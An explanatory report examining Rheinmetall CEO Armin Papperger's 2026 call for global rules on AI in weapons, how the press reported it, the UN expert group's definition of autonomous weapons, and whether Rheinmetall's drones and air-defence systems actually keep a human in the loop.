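# The Rheinmetall chief's call for nuclear-style rules on AI in weapons

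## What Papperger said at Eurosatory

Armin Papperger is the chief executive of Rheinmetall, one of Germany's largest arms manufacturers. In June 2026 he told the German news agency dpa that the world needs rules on AI in weapons, similar to those on nuclear weapons, so that people rather than machines keep deciding when to fire.

Armies use AI in weapons for tasks such as steering vehicles, keeping drones on course and proposing targets to soldiers. An autonomous weapon goes further by identifying, selecting and attacking a target without human intervention. Much of the argument concerns loitering munitions, drones that circle over an area, find a target and destroy it by crashing into it. Newspapers often call them kamikaze drones. Rheinmetall makes one, the FV-014. The photograph published with dpa's *Rheinmetall boss urges rules on AI use in weapons* (2026) shows Papperger pointing out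 where its warhead is.

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, already applies to all of these weapons. It requires attackers to aim only at military targets, to spare civilians, and to call off an attack if the harm to civilians would be out of proportion to the military gain. None of its treaties has a rule specifically for autonomous weapons. States discuss whether to add one under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapon, such as blinding lasers. The CCW's 128 parties decide by consensus, so one state can block a proposal. In September 2026 they agreed on a text about autonomous weapons, but it is not legally binding (Fersen, 2026, *Deutschland lässt sich die Tür bei letalen autonomen Waffensystemen offen*).

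### Papperger, Rheinmetall and the fair

Papperger has run Rheinmetall since 2013. *The US's Trojan horse in Europe*, a profile by Mathieu and Trujillo for the French magazine L'Express, describes a phone call on 27 February 2022, three days after Russia attacked Ukraine. The German defence minister, Christine Lambrecht, asked him how many weapons he could deliver quickly, and he immediately answered €42 billion worth. That morning the chancellor, Olaf Scholz, had announced a special fund of €100 billion for the German army. Rheinmetall has since secured nearly 40% of it.

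The company has grown very fast on orders like these. Its sales rose from about €5.7 billion in 2021, according to the news site stol.it, to €9.9 billion in 2025, according to the German antimilitarist research group IMI (2026), which also puts its workforce at more than 33,000. Its order book stood at €63.8 billion at the end of 2025, more than six years of sales at that year's rate. In the first nine months of 2026, sales rose another 38% to €8.4 billion (*Rheinmetall Aktie stürzt nach Gewinnwarnung ab*, 2026). Rheinmetall had hoped for €14 to €14.5 billion over the whole year, but in November it cut its forecast to €13.2 billion (Schleu, *Trotz starkem Quartal*, 2026). Papperger's target for the end of the decade is €40 to €50 billion.

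In a stock-exchange notice of 3 June 2026, about two weeks before the interview appeared, Rheinmetall (2026) also announced the sale of its automotive business and said it would focus entirely on defence.

Papperger spoke to dpa at Eurosatory, a defence exhibition at Villepinte, near Paris, where manufacturers show weapons to armies and make deals. On 18 June, Rheinmetall (2026) announced a memorandum with the American firm General Atomics Electromagnetic Systems to explore joint production of Vektrex, a guided artillery shell. dpa published the interview the next morning, on the last day of the fair.

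### The interview, claim by claim

The German text is the better guide to what Papperger said because it quotes him directly, while the English version almost entirely paraphrases him. The Austrian business magazine trend carried the German text as *Rheinmetall-Chef ist für Verbot von KI-Waffeneinsatz* (2026).

Papperger began with the pace of technology, saying that a great deal will be possible in the next ten years and that "das geht exponentiell nach oben" ("it is going up exponentially"). dpa reports no figure and no measure of what is growing, so it is safest to read "exponentially" as "very fast" rather than in the mathematical sense of growth by a constant factor in each period.

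In the comparison that made the headlines, Papperger said one would have to lay down rules similar to those for nuclear weapons, "wo man eben sagt, hier sind die Grenzen" ("where you simply say, here are the limits"). The English version's "clear limits" is a little firmer than the original. Nuclear weapons fall under many different rules, from limits on which states may own them to bans on testing, and dpa does not report which of these he had in mind. It also does not report any specific limit he wanted for AI, or any way of checking that armies kept to it.

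Papperger said companies and individuals cannot draw the line, and that it has to be drawn "über einen Ethikrat oder über eine UN-Resolution" (through an ethics council or a UN resolution). To a German reader, *Ethikrat* suggests the German Ethics Council, a panel of experts that advises the government and parliament but does not make law, whereas a UN resolution is a decision by states. He did not specify in the interview whether he meant a national or an international council, or which UN body should pass the resolution.

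In the German version, the rules are for the *Einsatz* (use) of AI-controlled weapons, a detail missing from the English version. A rule on use alone would leave companies free to build such weapons and armies free to store them. But *Einsatz* comes from dpa's paraphrase and may not be Papperger's own word, so it is weak evidence of what he meant.

Rheinmetall makes drones, military vehicles and ships that steer themselves, partly using AI, but Papperger said it makes "kein einziges System" (not a single system) in which a human does not take the final decision. He called this the firm's ethical approach and used the English term "human in the loop", which means that a person must approve each attack before the weapon can carry it out. Outsiders can test this claim more easily than any other in the interview, because a single product that works otherwise would refute it. The claim covers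 only what Rheinmetall makes now, and dpa reports no promise about what it will build in future.

Papperger said the technology to hand the decision to AI already exists, but that neither Rheinmetall nor its NATO customers want to do that. The dpa text includes no confirmation from any government of his claim about the NATO customers.

Finally, Papperger said that things would become difficult ("schwierig") if a hostile army in a conflict somewhere in the world left the final decision to AI. Rules that apply worldwide would be important to prevent this, he said. In the text that dpa published, he did not explain what the difficulty would be. He may have meant that an army that waits for human approval would lose to one that does not, and would then have to give up its own restraint, but dpa does not report him saying so.

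### "Ban", "rules" and a treaty he did not mention

dpa gave its German text the headline "Rheinmetall-Chef ist für Verbot von KI-Waffeneinsatz": Rheinmetall's chief favours a ban on the use of AI weapons. Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Rüstungsbranche*, which went online at 05:22 on 19 June, has it, and so do trend and the Austrian daily Kurier. The word *Verbot*, ban, appears nowhere in the article underneath. dpa's English headline has Papperger urging "rules".

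The German version has some merit, since a rule that requires a human to take the final decision does ban weapons that take it alone. But a ban on "the use of AI weapons" sounds much wider. It would seem to cover drones and vehicles that only steer by AI, and Rheinmetall sells those. The photo caption in the Ostfriesen-Zeitung, a few lines below the headline, describes Papperger as backing autonomous weapons systems so long as a human has the last word.

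Other outlets emphasized different points in their headlines. The Lithuanian news site Lrytas' *Bendrovės „Rheinmetall“ vadovas ragina nustatyti DI naudojimo ginkluose taisykles* (2026) keeps to "rules". StratPost published the same English dpa text as *Rheinmetall CEO Urges Human Control of AI Weapons*. In the headline of wallstreetONLINE's *Rheinmetall-Chef zieht die rote Linie* (2026), Papperger draws a red line: AI must never take over the trigger. This is a fair enough summary of his view, but dpa mentions neither a red line nor a trigger.

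A smaller but more important change appears in the summary above Kurier's article *Rheinmetall-Chef ist für Verbot von KI-Waffeneinsatz* (2026). According to the paper, AI produces the summary and an editor checks it. In the summary, Papperger demands rules that are "weltweit verbindlich" (binding worldwide), whereas in dpa's text they are "weltweit gültig" (valid worldwide). A code of conduct can be valid worldwide without binding anyone, and one of the main disagreements between governments is whether rules on autonomous weapons should bind states.

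The stock-market site boerse-global.de went furthest in its 20 June article, *Rheinmetall CEO Demands Global AI Weapons Ban* (2026), which describes Papperger as calling for "binding international law" and a UN resolution modelled on the nuclear non-proliferation treaties. The best known of these is the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which limits nuclear weapons to five recognised states and commits them to pursue disarmament. dpa's text does not mention a treaty or non-proliferation and contains no call for binding law.

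The site's next article, *Rheinmetall's Ethical AI Push and Japan Ambitions Can't Halt a 40% Slide* (2026), adds that the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, had recently classified the risks of autonomous AI weapons as significant. This claim is probably based on the OECD's *Rheinmetall CEO Calls for Ban on Autonomous AI Weapons*, an entry in a database of AI incidents. Software wrote the entry from news of Papperger's interview, and a notice on the page warns readers not to take its contents as the OECD's official views. If the entry is the source, the article treated a summary of the interview as independent support for what Papperger said in it.

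### Rheinmetall's commercial interest

Rheinmetall earns money from AI in weapons and wants to earn more. Franz Enders, writing for IMI in June 2026, traces its drone business to a reconnaissance drone of the late 1990s. Since 2021 it has worked with the Israeli firm UVision on loitering munitions, and in 2025 the two announced a joint factory in Sardinia. The German government then placed a first order with Rheinmetall for loitering munitions worth about €300 million, under a framework contract that apparently allows up to €1 billion. Two younger German companies, Helsing and Stark Defence, hold contracts of similar size.

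Enders, a critic of the company, notes that Papperger has often publicly doubted whether drones decide wars, preferring to stress heavy equipment. Rheinmetall's orders are still mostly for tanks, guns and ammunition, but the company is clearly moving beyond them. In September 2026 Papperger talked about humanoid robots and cruise missiles, saying in Euronews' *Rheinmetall CEO* (2026), "Robots will come, that is absolutely clear."

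A worldwide rule requiring a human to make the final decision would not ban anything Rheinmetall now sells, by its chief's account, but it would restrict any competitor that sold weapons without that step. AI that steers, navigates or proposes targets would remain legal. Rheinmetall would, however, give up the chance to sell a kind of weapon that Papperger says is technically possible today and that some army may one day want to buy. On balance, the rule he described suits the company's present business well. The interview does not establish why he called for it.

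The German parliament's lobby register gives limited evidence on whether Rheinmetall was pressing for such a rule at home. The company's entry of 1 July 2026, Deutscher Bundestag's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026), lists no specific legislative projects. It puts the company's 2025 lobbying spending at between €820,001 and €830,000 and names Papperger as one of eleven people who lobby for it. The register covers only the German parliament and federal government, so it would not show an approach to the UN or another state.

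### Few reactions

The interview seems to have provoked little public response. dpa quotes only Papperger, and trend, Kurier and StratPost printed the text without adding a reply from a politician, a campaign group or a rival such as Helsing or Stark.

Politicians' and campaigners' statements at other times give some idea of where they stand. On 12 May, five weeks before the interview, peace activists demonstrated outside Rheinmetall's headquarters in Düsseldorf during the day of its shareholders' meeting. In their press kit, DFG-VK's *Rheinmetall entrüsten!* (2026), they called for an end to arms exports, an effective law to control them and the company's conversion to civilian products. People who want Rheinmetall to stop making weapons are unlikely to be satisfied with a rule about who fires them. *Stegner fordert klarere Regeln für KI-Waffen* (2026) reported that in December Ralf Stegner,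 a Social Democratic member of the German parliament, asked for clearer rules on how the German armed forces use autonomous weapons. That is closer to Papperger's subject, but Stegner was commenting on the defence ministry's plans for AI, six months after the interview.

### The ideas that need examining

Papperger took a good deal for granted in a few sentences:

- that there is a recognisable point at which a weapon stops helping a soldier and starts deciding for itself;
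- that a human takes the "final decision" in every system Rheinmetall makes, and that this decision is a real one when the machine has found the target and time is short;
- that an enemy who let AI decide would create a difficulty, and that global rules could prevent it;
- that the rules on nuclear weapons set limits which states respect;
- that similar rules could work for AI, which is largely software and much easier to copy and hide than a nuclear warhead;
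- that an ethics council or a UN resolution could set them.

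## Which weapons decide for themselves

Governments argued for about ten years before they agreed on a description of an autonomous weapon. As late as January 2025, ASIL Insights (2025), a bulletin of the American Society of International Law, found no consensus definition in international law. The Group of Governmental Experts, where the CCW's parties discuss these weapons, reached agreement on 4 September 2026, eleven weeks after Papperger's interview. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, calls the result a "working characterization", and the text leaves states free to change it. The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reports that countries agreed in November to open a path towards an international agreement, which may soon give them reason to change the description.

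### The UN text, clause by clause

Aurel Sari, an international lawyer, quotes the adopted wording in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). The table sets it beside the draft of December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025). (LAWS is the UN's abbreviation for lethal autonomous weapons systems.)

| Part of the definition | Draft, December 2025 | Adopted text, September 2026 |
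|---|---|---|
| The thing itself | a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technological components | a combination of weapons and technological components "operating together" |
| What it does | "can identify, select, and engage a target" | "is capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" |
| Effect | not in the main sentence | "in a way that results in loss of life" |
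| Role of people | "without intervention by a human operator in the execution of these tasks" | "without intervention by a human being operating the system" |
| Targets that people set in advance | setting the parameters of a target does not take the weapon out of the definition | the same, with a new exception where people have picked the specific target or group of targets |

Identifying a target means recognising an object as, say, a tank. Selecting it means choosing that tank to attack, and engaging it means firing at it or crashing into it. Many ordinary weapons do part of this by themselves. A guided missile, for example, can engage a tank after a pilot has chosen it. *Target Selection by Machines* (Sari, Lieber Institute, 2026) treats selection without human intervention as the core of the definition.

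The word "identify" has been contentious. A July 2024 draft, discussed in the British disarmament group Article 36's *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024), had only "select and engage". So did the September 2025 draft, when the choice of verbs was one of the most debated issues of the week, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*. In den Bosch put "identify" back in December 2025. Acheson (2026), in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, reports that some observers feared this would narrow the definition. If a weapon has to identify, select and engage targets alone to count as autonomous, an army could say that its weapon was not autonomous because the soldier who typed in "tanks" had done the identifying. The sub-paragraph on target parameters blocks this argument.

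"Capable" may be the most important word in the adopted text. According to the United Nations transcript, in den Bosch said shortly before the adoption that the group understood the word to apply regardless of the purpose of a weapon's design or its primary function. The group had considered proposals to take these into account but did not adopt them. A gun with an automatic mode therefore counts as an autonomous weapon even when its crew fires it by hand. Papperger's assurance that a human takes the final decision in every Rheinmetall system concerns who decides rather than what the weapon is capable of. If the human step is a setting that the army can switch off, a weapon could fit his description and still be an autonomous weapon under the UN text.

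The words about loss of life reflect the group's mandate, which covers only lethal weapons. In the debate on 31 August, transcribed in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Panama's delegate objected to this limit, saying that "lethal" has no basis in humanitarian law because that law also protects civilians from injury and their property from damage. The explanation given by In den Bosch softens the limit considerably, because "is capable of" also applies to the manner of attack. A weapon that can kill still counts when it destroys an empty truck, but a machine that could damage equipment and never kill anyone would not.

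Sari's main criticism concerns the phrase "operating together". The earlier phrase, "functionally integrated", suggested that a component belonged to the weapon only if the weapon needed it to work. In Sari's example, a military weather station may help a missile battery, but the battery can fire without it. In den Bosch told the group that the new phrase meant the same as the old one, but Sari doubts this. In a network, a drone's camera might spot a vehicle, a computer at headquarters might classify it and a missile battery might fire. Sari argues that these parts may change from one attack to the next, so nobody can say in advance which combination is the weapon. That complicates any manufacturer's claim about its "systems", because an army may buy a drone that waits for human approval and then connect it to other software.

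The final text also dropped the phrase "in the execution of these tasks". A state could now argue that a soldier who flies a drone to the battlefield, then leaves it to find and attack targets on its own, has operated it and so intervened. The argument is weak because the whole sentence is still about identifying, selecting and engaging targets, but the December wording ruled it out more clearly.

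### The American and Red Cross definitions

The US Department of Defense has had a definition of autonomous weapons since 2012. *Target Selection by AWS* (Sari, 2026) cites the current version, in Directive 3000.09 of 25 January 2023. It covers a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The 2023 revision removed "human" before "operator", but Sari points out that this changed little because the directive defines an operator as a person.

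The directive has a second category, the semi-autonomous weapon, which attacks only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. The new exception in the UN text closely resembles this category. The directive bans neither category. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but not a human in the loop. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that the definitions should be updated rather than replaced.

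The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes humanitarian law and takes part in the UN talks, defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. It has said since 2021 that the person who launches such a weapon does not choose, or even know, the specific target or the exact time and place of the strike.

All three definitions depend on who selects the target. The UN text is the only one that includes "identify" or requires a capacity to kill, so the American and Red Cross definitions are somewhat wider. None of them requires AI. The UN's disarmament office (UNODA) explains in *What are LAWS?* that autonomy can come from a fixed sequence of actions and specific parameters as well as from AI that has learned from data. The rule Papperger asked for, on AI in weapons, would therefore miss some autonomous weapons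 and cover many that are not autonomous.

### In, on and out of the loop

"Human in the loop", Papperger's phrase for a person approving each attack, belongs to an older vocabulary that also has terms for two other arrangements:

- With a human on the loop, the weapon attacks by itself while a person watches and can stop it.
- With a human out of the loop, the weapon attacks by itself and nobody is able to stop it.

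If a soldier hesitates, looks away or loses the radio link, a weapon with that soldier in the loop does not attack, while a weapon with the soldier only on the loop attacks anyway. How well a soldier on the loop can prevent mistaken attacks therefore depends on how much time there is to notice a mistake and stop the weapon.

The UN text uses none of these terms, but it is fairly clear how they fit. A weapon that cannot fire without approval needs human intervention, so it is not autonomous. A weapon with a human on the loop is autonomous because it can attack without the supervisor's help, even though the supervisor can stop it. The American directive also explicitly counts "operator-supervised" weapons as autonomous.

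A weapon can also move between these positions during a single flight. A drone may wait for approval while its pilot can reach it, then abandon the attack or carry on alone if the enemy jams the signal. What it does depends on its software and settings, so an observer on the ground could not tell by looking at it.

### Control and judgement

A person can be in the loop without making any important decision. Critics of autonomous weapons therefore ask for "meaningful human control", a phrase the group Article 36 introduced in 2013. The group argued that someone who presses a fire button because a computer prompts them, without understanding the situation, does not really control the weapon. States have never agreed on how much understanding, time or power to intervene a person needs for control to be meaningful.

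In its *General statement* (2024) to the expert group, the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, a Swiss foundation, raised the same worry. It warned of "nominal human control" and cited research on automation bias, people's tendency to accept what a machine proposes without enough checking, which increases as systems become more autonomous.

Less obviously, someone can also have a good deal of control over an attack without being in the loop when it happens, for instance by sending a weapon for ten minutes into a stretch of sea where only warships sail. The ICRC accepts this. In the debate on the human-control paragraph, also transcribed in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), its delegate said that humanitarian law requires people to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon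 itself directly.

The expert group's December draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", but by the last week of talks the phrase had become "control and human judgment". Under the December draft, armies were to ensure human judgement and control by limiting the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks that a weapon could carry out alone. They were also to make sure that people could deactivate the weapon in time, or that it would destroy or neutralise itself, and that it could not significantly change the parameters of its mission without human intervention.

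The new word order detaches "human" from "control". Israel welcomed the change. Its delegate said the old phrase was easily read as ongoing human control over a weapon in operation, whereas people can also exercise judgement through a weapon's design, its operating limits, the planning of a mission and the decision to activate it. The United Kingdom also supported the change, describing human mechanisms as only one part of the controls that may be needed. Portugal had insisted that control must be inherently human. Greece preferred the old wording but accepted the new one, saying the text made clear that humans exercise the control.

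In den Bosch described the outcome to the CCW's parties the following week as requiring control and human judgement, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. States disagree about how much it requires. Just before the adoption, Türkiye stated for the record that the phrase sets no legal standard beyond existing humanitarian law and does not mean constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use. Russia said at the later meeting that states should choose the forms and methods of control themselves.

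The ICRC agrees with Türkiye that the requirement is not new, but draws nearly the opposite conclusion. It argued that because the law already obliges armies to anticipate and limit the effects of their weapons, the measures listed in the text are a minimum that no state may treat as optional. Canada denied that the measures were existing or cumulative obligations. So a state that says it accepts "control and human judgment" may mean that a person must be able to foresee and limit each attack, or only that it will keep obeying the law as it understands it. Human Rights Watch, which wants a treaty, reports that the final text no longer refers to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Those terms would have helped define what a commander has to know about a weapon before using it.

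### Five cases

A landmine is the simplest weapon that attacks without anyone choosing the victim. A soldier decides where to lay it and when to arm it, but a footstep or the weight of a vehicle sets it off, perhaps years later. *Governing Lethal Autonomous Weapons in a New Era of Military AI* (Al Qubaisi, 2025) counts mines as autonomous weapons for this reason, while the American directive excludes them by name. Under the UN text, the answer depends on whether a pressure plate "identifies" anything. That seems a stretch, since the plate reacts only to weight and cannot tell a soldier from a farmer. A mine with sensors that recognise particular vehicles would fit the text much better. Papperger was talking about AI, which a simple mine does not contain. If his rule did extend to mines, it would forbid those that the victim sets off and allow those that a watching soldier detonates.

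An air-defence gun in automatic mode is harder to dismiss, because many people would want an army to have one. The crew decides when to switch the mode on and which part of the sky to cover. The gun detects an incoming missile, classifies it as a threat from its speed and course, and fires. The American Phalanx gun has protected warships in this way since 1980. Singapore said in Geneva, using air defence as its example, that a human is unlikely to be able to intervene meaningfully when a threat arrives within seconds. All three definitions cover such a gun. The UN text does so only if the gun can kill, and a gun that can hit a crewed aircraft plainly meets that condition.

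If Papperger's rule means that a person must approve each shot, it forbids the automatic mode, and the alternative may be to let the missile hit the ship. A sensible rule would probably need an exception for defence against missiles and other objects with no one aboard. The American directive similarly exempts some supervised defensive weapons from the special review by senior officials that other autonomous weapons need. dpa reports no such exception in Papperger's remarks.

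Next, suppose an operator sees a tank through a loitering munition's camera, marks it and orders the attack. The enemy then jams the radio link, and the munition follows the tank by itself and hits it. A human chose this target at most a few minutes before impact. Under the American directive, the weapon would count as semi-autonomous, and the new exception in the UN text suggests a similar classification. Papperger's rule would allow the attack because a person approved it.

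Ireland objected that such exceptions overlook time and distance. Its delegate said the operator's original assessment becomes less reliable the longer a weapon travels. The tank's crew may surrender, or an ambulance may stop beside it. Humanitarian law might then require calling off the attack, but with the link gone nobody could do so. Brazil proposed wording to address this. Germany was still studying it but agreed that excluding "fire-and-forget" weapons, which guide themselves after launch, could make the definition too narrow. The understandings that in den Bosch recorded on the last day include no limit on time or distance. A rule about the final human decision has the same gap unless it also limits how long before the strike that decision can be made.

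In the fourth case, the same munition has a different order, to attack any tank in this valley during the next half hour. A person has chosen the type of target, the place and the period. The machine decides whether an object is a tank, which tank to hit and when. If it mistakes a tractor for a tank, nobody will have looked at the tractor. The American and Red Cross definitions both cover this weapon. So does the UN text, according to in den Bosch, who said that a weapon still falls within the definition if people give it a class of targets and it determines which objects in that class to attack.

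The hard cases fall between this order and the one before it. The new exception lets people pick a "specific group of targets", which in den Bosch illustrated with a particular formation that they have identified. An order to destroy the six tanks on that road seems to qualify. Bangladesh wanted the words "group of specific targets" instead, so that a human would have to determine every target in the group. Otherwise, its delegate argued, the machine could still choose among them. A column of tanks may also split up, or a civilian lorry may join it, and then the weapon must work out what belongs to the group.

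It is also unclear how the exception fits with the word "capable". A munition that can hunt any tank in a valley keeps that ability when its operator points it at one particular tank. In den Bosch said that any system with the capability falls within the definition. Taken literally, this would limit the exception to weapons that can attack only what a person has picked, and the munition in the previous case might count as autonomous after all. He also said that the provisions belong together as a package, but that does not settle the question.

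The meaning of "final decision" matters most in the any-tank attack. If Papperger's rule requires a human to approve each strike, it would forbid the attack. But a manufacturer could plausibly say that the officer who ordered the attack took the final decision.

Software that only proposes targets is at the other end of the range. It might compare drone footage with intercepted calls and give an officer a list of buildings to strike. The officer decides on each building before any attack, which a separate weapon then carries out. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, notes that Israel has reportedly used such software in Gaza and that the expert group's draft definition would not cover it. Papperger's rule would also allow it, since the AI cannot fire.

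Yet the software may have more influence over who dies than the autopilot of a loitering munition does. An officer who sees only the software's list never considers the buildings it left out, and may not have the time or information to reject the ones it included. The same program would also become part of an autonomous weapon, with no change to its code, if an army connected it directly to a weapon and removed the officer.

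### What a "final" decision is about

"Human in the loop" ordinarily means that a person decides on each individual target. Of the cases above, that reading allows the marked tank and the list of proposals, and forbids the weapon that hunts for any tank and the automatic gun. It is the most natural reading of what Papperger told dpa, though the published text includes no definition from him. Bangladesh took much the same position in Geneva when it said that human control should not end with defining a category of targets.

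A looser reading of the rule lets a person decide on a type of target. An officer who sends a munition after any tank in a valley would satisfy the rule. Civilians' protection would then depend on how narrow the order is and how well the machine recognises tanks. A munition that searches a town for a week puts civilians at much greater risk than one that searches an empty desert for half an hour.

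On the loosest reading, a person only has to approve the mission. Türkiye comes close to this in its statement, accepting autonomous functions, such as self-protection and navigation, within mission parameters that a human has authorised beforehand. If those functions included selecting targets, a commander could approve an operation and leave every later choice to the machines.

A "final" human decision is the last one before an attack, so the word does not settle which of these readings is meant. Every attack follows some last human decision, even if it was to bury a mine ten years earlier. A rule that requires a final human decision, without specifying what the person must decide about and how soon before the attack, would therefore permit every weapon described here.

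## Whether a human really decides in Rheinmetall's systems

Papperger said that a human takes the final decision in every system Rheinmetall makes. According to dpa, he meant that a person decides whether the weapon uses force. The company's brochures and press releases support this claim for its attack drones, with some gaps, but not for some of its defensive weapons, which seem able to fire without anyone approving the shot.

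These documents don't prove how a weapon works, because Rheinmetall wrote them to sell weapons. The company has reason to play up both automation, which attracts armies, and human control, which reassures parliaments and the public.

### The FV-014 drone

Rheinmetall promises "continuous human-in-the-loop control" of its FV-014 drone on the product page *Loitering Munition System FV-014*. An operator at a ground station can identify targets, order an attack and abort it. The company repeated the promise in August in *Successful launch of the FV-014 Loitering Munition System* (2026) and said that a flight of up to 70 minutes gives the operator enough time to select a target and decide. When Germany ordered the drone in April, Euronews (2026) reported that a soldier ultimately gives the go-ahead for combat.

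According to the product page, automated routines cover the whole chain of action, from navigation to identifying, prioritising and "combating" targets. In a June press release, *Eurosatory 2026* (2026), Rheinmetall claimed only that the routines "assist with navigation and target detection". The difference matters because an operator who receives a ranked list of targets may never look at those near the bottom. Rheinmetall does not explain what "combating" means. It probably means steering the drone into a target that the operator has approved, since the company promises human control in the same passage.

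Rheinmetall also gives the drone's range as up to 100 kilometres but the range of its data link as 60. Beyond 60 kilometres, an operator who relied on that link alone could neither approve an attack nor stop one. A second ground station or another drone might relay the signal, or the 100 kilometres might include distance flown in circles. Rheinmetall offers neither explanation, and it does not say what the drone does if the enemy jams the link. DPA's *Rheinmetall unveils mobile launcher for attack drones at Paris fair* (2026) reports only that a drone that finds no target in its assigned time crashes in a controlled way where it is unlikely to do damage. That is a sensible default, but it does not cover a drone that has found a target and lost contact with its operator.

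One operator can also control several FV-014s as a swarm. Rheinmetall promises human control here too, but does not say whether the operator approves each target or the attack as a whole.

### The container launcher

At Eurosatory the company also showed a container that holds up to 18 of these drones. Rheinmetall called the launcher "a fully autonomous, modular, and networked weapon system" in *World premiere at Eurosatory 2026* (2026), published three days before Papperger's interview. "Autonomous" here seems to mean that the container can stand without a crew, so the description may not contradict the chief executive, although it sounds as if it does. The container has its own power supply, stays on standby until it receives a command, and then switches itself on. People can launch the drones from a distance.

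A person starts the launch, but the drones may then fly for more than an hour before they attack anything. The company writes that one operator can control several drones launched in a single salvo, but does not mention who approves their attacks. It did promise a human in the loop in its release on the FV-014 the day before, and that promise presumably still holds when the same drone is launched from a container.

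It is not clear how many people would share the work. In *Eurosatory 2026*, a report from the fair, Paizs (2026) judged from the cramped workspace that the container has room for at most two operators, though Rheinmetall had not confirmed the crew size. Operators elsewhere could take over some of the drones by remote control.

### The Battlesuite network

Battlesuite is software that connects drones, vehicles, sensors and headquarters. Rheinmetall's *DSEI 2025* (2025) describes it as a "central hub for data flow and decision-making", supported by AI. Armies can connect other applications to it, including AI that classifies targets. SoldierMod's *Connecting the battlespace*, a promotional article based on an interview with Rheinmetall sales manager Mathias Bickel, puts human control "at the centre of decision-making". Bickel also described work on letting one soldier control several drones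 with different missions.

Neither the 2025 release nor the Battlesuite release from this year's fair, Rheinmetall's *Eurosatory 2026* (2026), states that a person must approve an attack. That may be because Battlesuite fires nothing itself. It passes information to weapons that have their own controls. But it also connects products from other companies, including the American firm Anduril, and Papperger's assurance does not cover those. Rheinmetall also advertises that armies can add new AI functions without recertifying the entire infrastructure. An update after delivery could therefore change how work is divided between soldier and machine.

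### Skyranger and Skynex

The Skyranger is a gun turret on a vehicle, built to shoot down drones and aircraft. It has a commander and a gunner. Rheinmetall's *Oerlikon Skyranger Mobile Air Defence System* states that the crew controls engagements from the gunner's console, and that algorithms classify the targets and "support the operators in their decision making". EDR Magazine's *Rheinmetall Skyranger family* describes this support as a program that proposes a classification to the operator. The turret also detects and follows targets automatically, according to Rheinmetall's *Oerlikon Skyranger 30 for Lynx*. A version with a laser also selects whether to use the gun, a missile or the laser, according to Fiorenza's *Rheinmetall introduces Skyranger 30 with high-energy laser*, written for the defence publisher Janes.

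The gunner seems to make the final decision on a target that software has found, tracked and probably identified. The brochure does not say that the gun cannot fire without the gunner.

Skynex protects fixed sites such as airfields and power plants with unmanned guns that a crew controls from a container. Its software assesses threats, assigns guns to them and recommends engagements. Rheinmetall's *Oerlikon Skynex Air Defence System* lists "manual or automatic weapon engagement control for several weapons on one console" among the system's features. Once the software has assigned a target to a gun, the gun can "autonomously track and engage" it. According to Rheinmetall's web page *Networked air defence*, a processor in the gun calculates and executes the engagement automatically while a remote command centre watches and checks.

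The most natural reading of the brochure is that Skynex has a manual mode with a human in the loop and an automatic mode with a human on the loop. A more cautious reading, which the brochure does not rule out, is that an operator orders every engagement and "automatic" describes only the aiming and timing of the shots. The brochure does contain some evidence that people limit the pace of engagements, since an army that wants more simultaneous engagements can add two operator consoles to the usual four.

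Rheinmetall and its partner Halcon have also been developing a missile for Skynex, with a launcher that could fire up to five missiles per second at individually assigned targets. A person who had to approve each launch at that rate would have a fifth of a second, about as long as it takes to react to a light coming on. A human could therefore only approve targets in batches or switch the system on beforehand.

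### StrikeShield

StrikeShield, which Papperger did not mention, is the hardest case for his claim. It protects a military vehicle by detecting an incoming missile and destroying it with a directed blast just before it hits. Rheinmetall's *StrikeShield* describes the system as "automated defensive weaponry" that works in milliseconds. ADS, the group company behind an earlier generation, wrote of that version's "automated defensive firing capabilities". Rheinmetall still offers StrikeShield on its current web page, *Active protection systems*.

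The crew switches StrikeShield on, but the system then fires automatically, because nobody can approve a shot in milliseconds. Few people would object to this, as with the automatic guns on warships. Still, the blast happens close to anyone standing beside the vehicle, and the company itself raises the issue of safety for infantry and non-combatants. It reports a trial in which the only damage to dummies a few metres away was marked clothing.

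### How far the claim holds

If a final decision means approving each use of force, then StrikeShield makes the "not a single system" claim false, and Skynex in its automatic mode probably does too. The claim is true of both only if switching the weapon on counts as a final decision.

Papperger may have been thinking only of drones and armed vehicles. Everything Rheinmetall has published about these products is consistent with a narrower claim, that none of its weapons attacks people or vehicles on the ground without a person's approval. On the web page for its Mission Master ground robots, some of which can carry weapons, the company commits to keeping a human in the loop in all armed operations, so that it is "never a machine that decides when to open fire".

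Public documents cannot confirm even the narrower claim. An outsider would need to know whether the human approval step is a setting that an army can change, what the FV-014 does when it loses its link, and whether a swarm needs one approval or many. Rheinmetall's engineers and customers presumably know, but the company has not published the answers.

### Eighteen drones and one operator

Even if a person approves every attack, that approval may give them little real control. Hypothetically, all 18 drones from one container could reach an area together and each report a target to the same operator within the same minute. Rheinmetall has not described such an attack, but its launcher can carry that many drones, and the company advertises that one person can control several.

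The operator has 60 seconds for 18 targets, or about 3.3 seconds each. In that time they must look at the picture, judge whether it shows a military target, check for civilians nearby and press a button. The time per target is the length of the period multiplied by the number of operators and divided by the number of targets. More operators therefore help in direct proportion, while approval by group does not help at all:

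| Arrangement | Approvals per operator | Time for each approval | Time to look at each target |
|---|---|---|---|
| One operator, each target separately | 18 | 3.3 seconds | 3.3 seconds |
| Two operators, each target separately | 9 | 6.7 seconds | 6.7 seconds |
| Six operators, each target separately | 3 | 20 seconds | 20 seconds |
| One operator, three groups of six | 3 | 20 seconds | 3.3 seconds |
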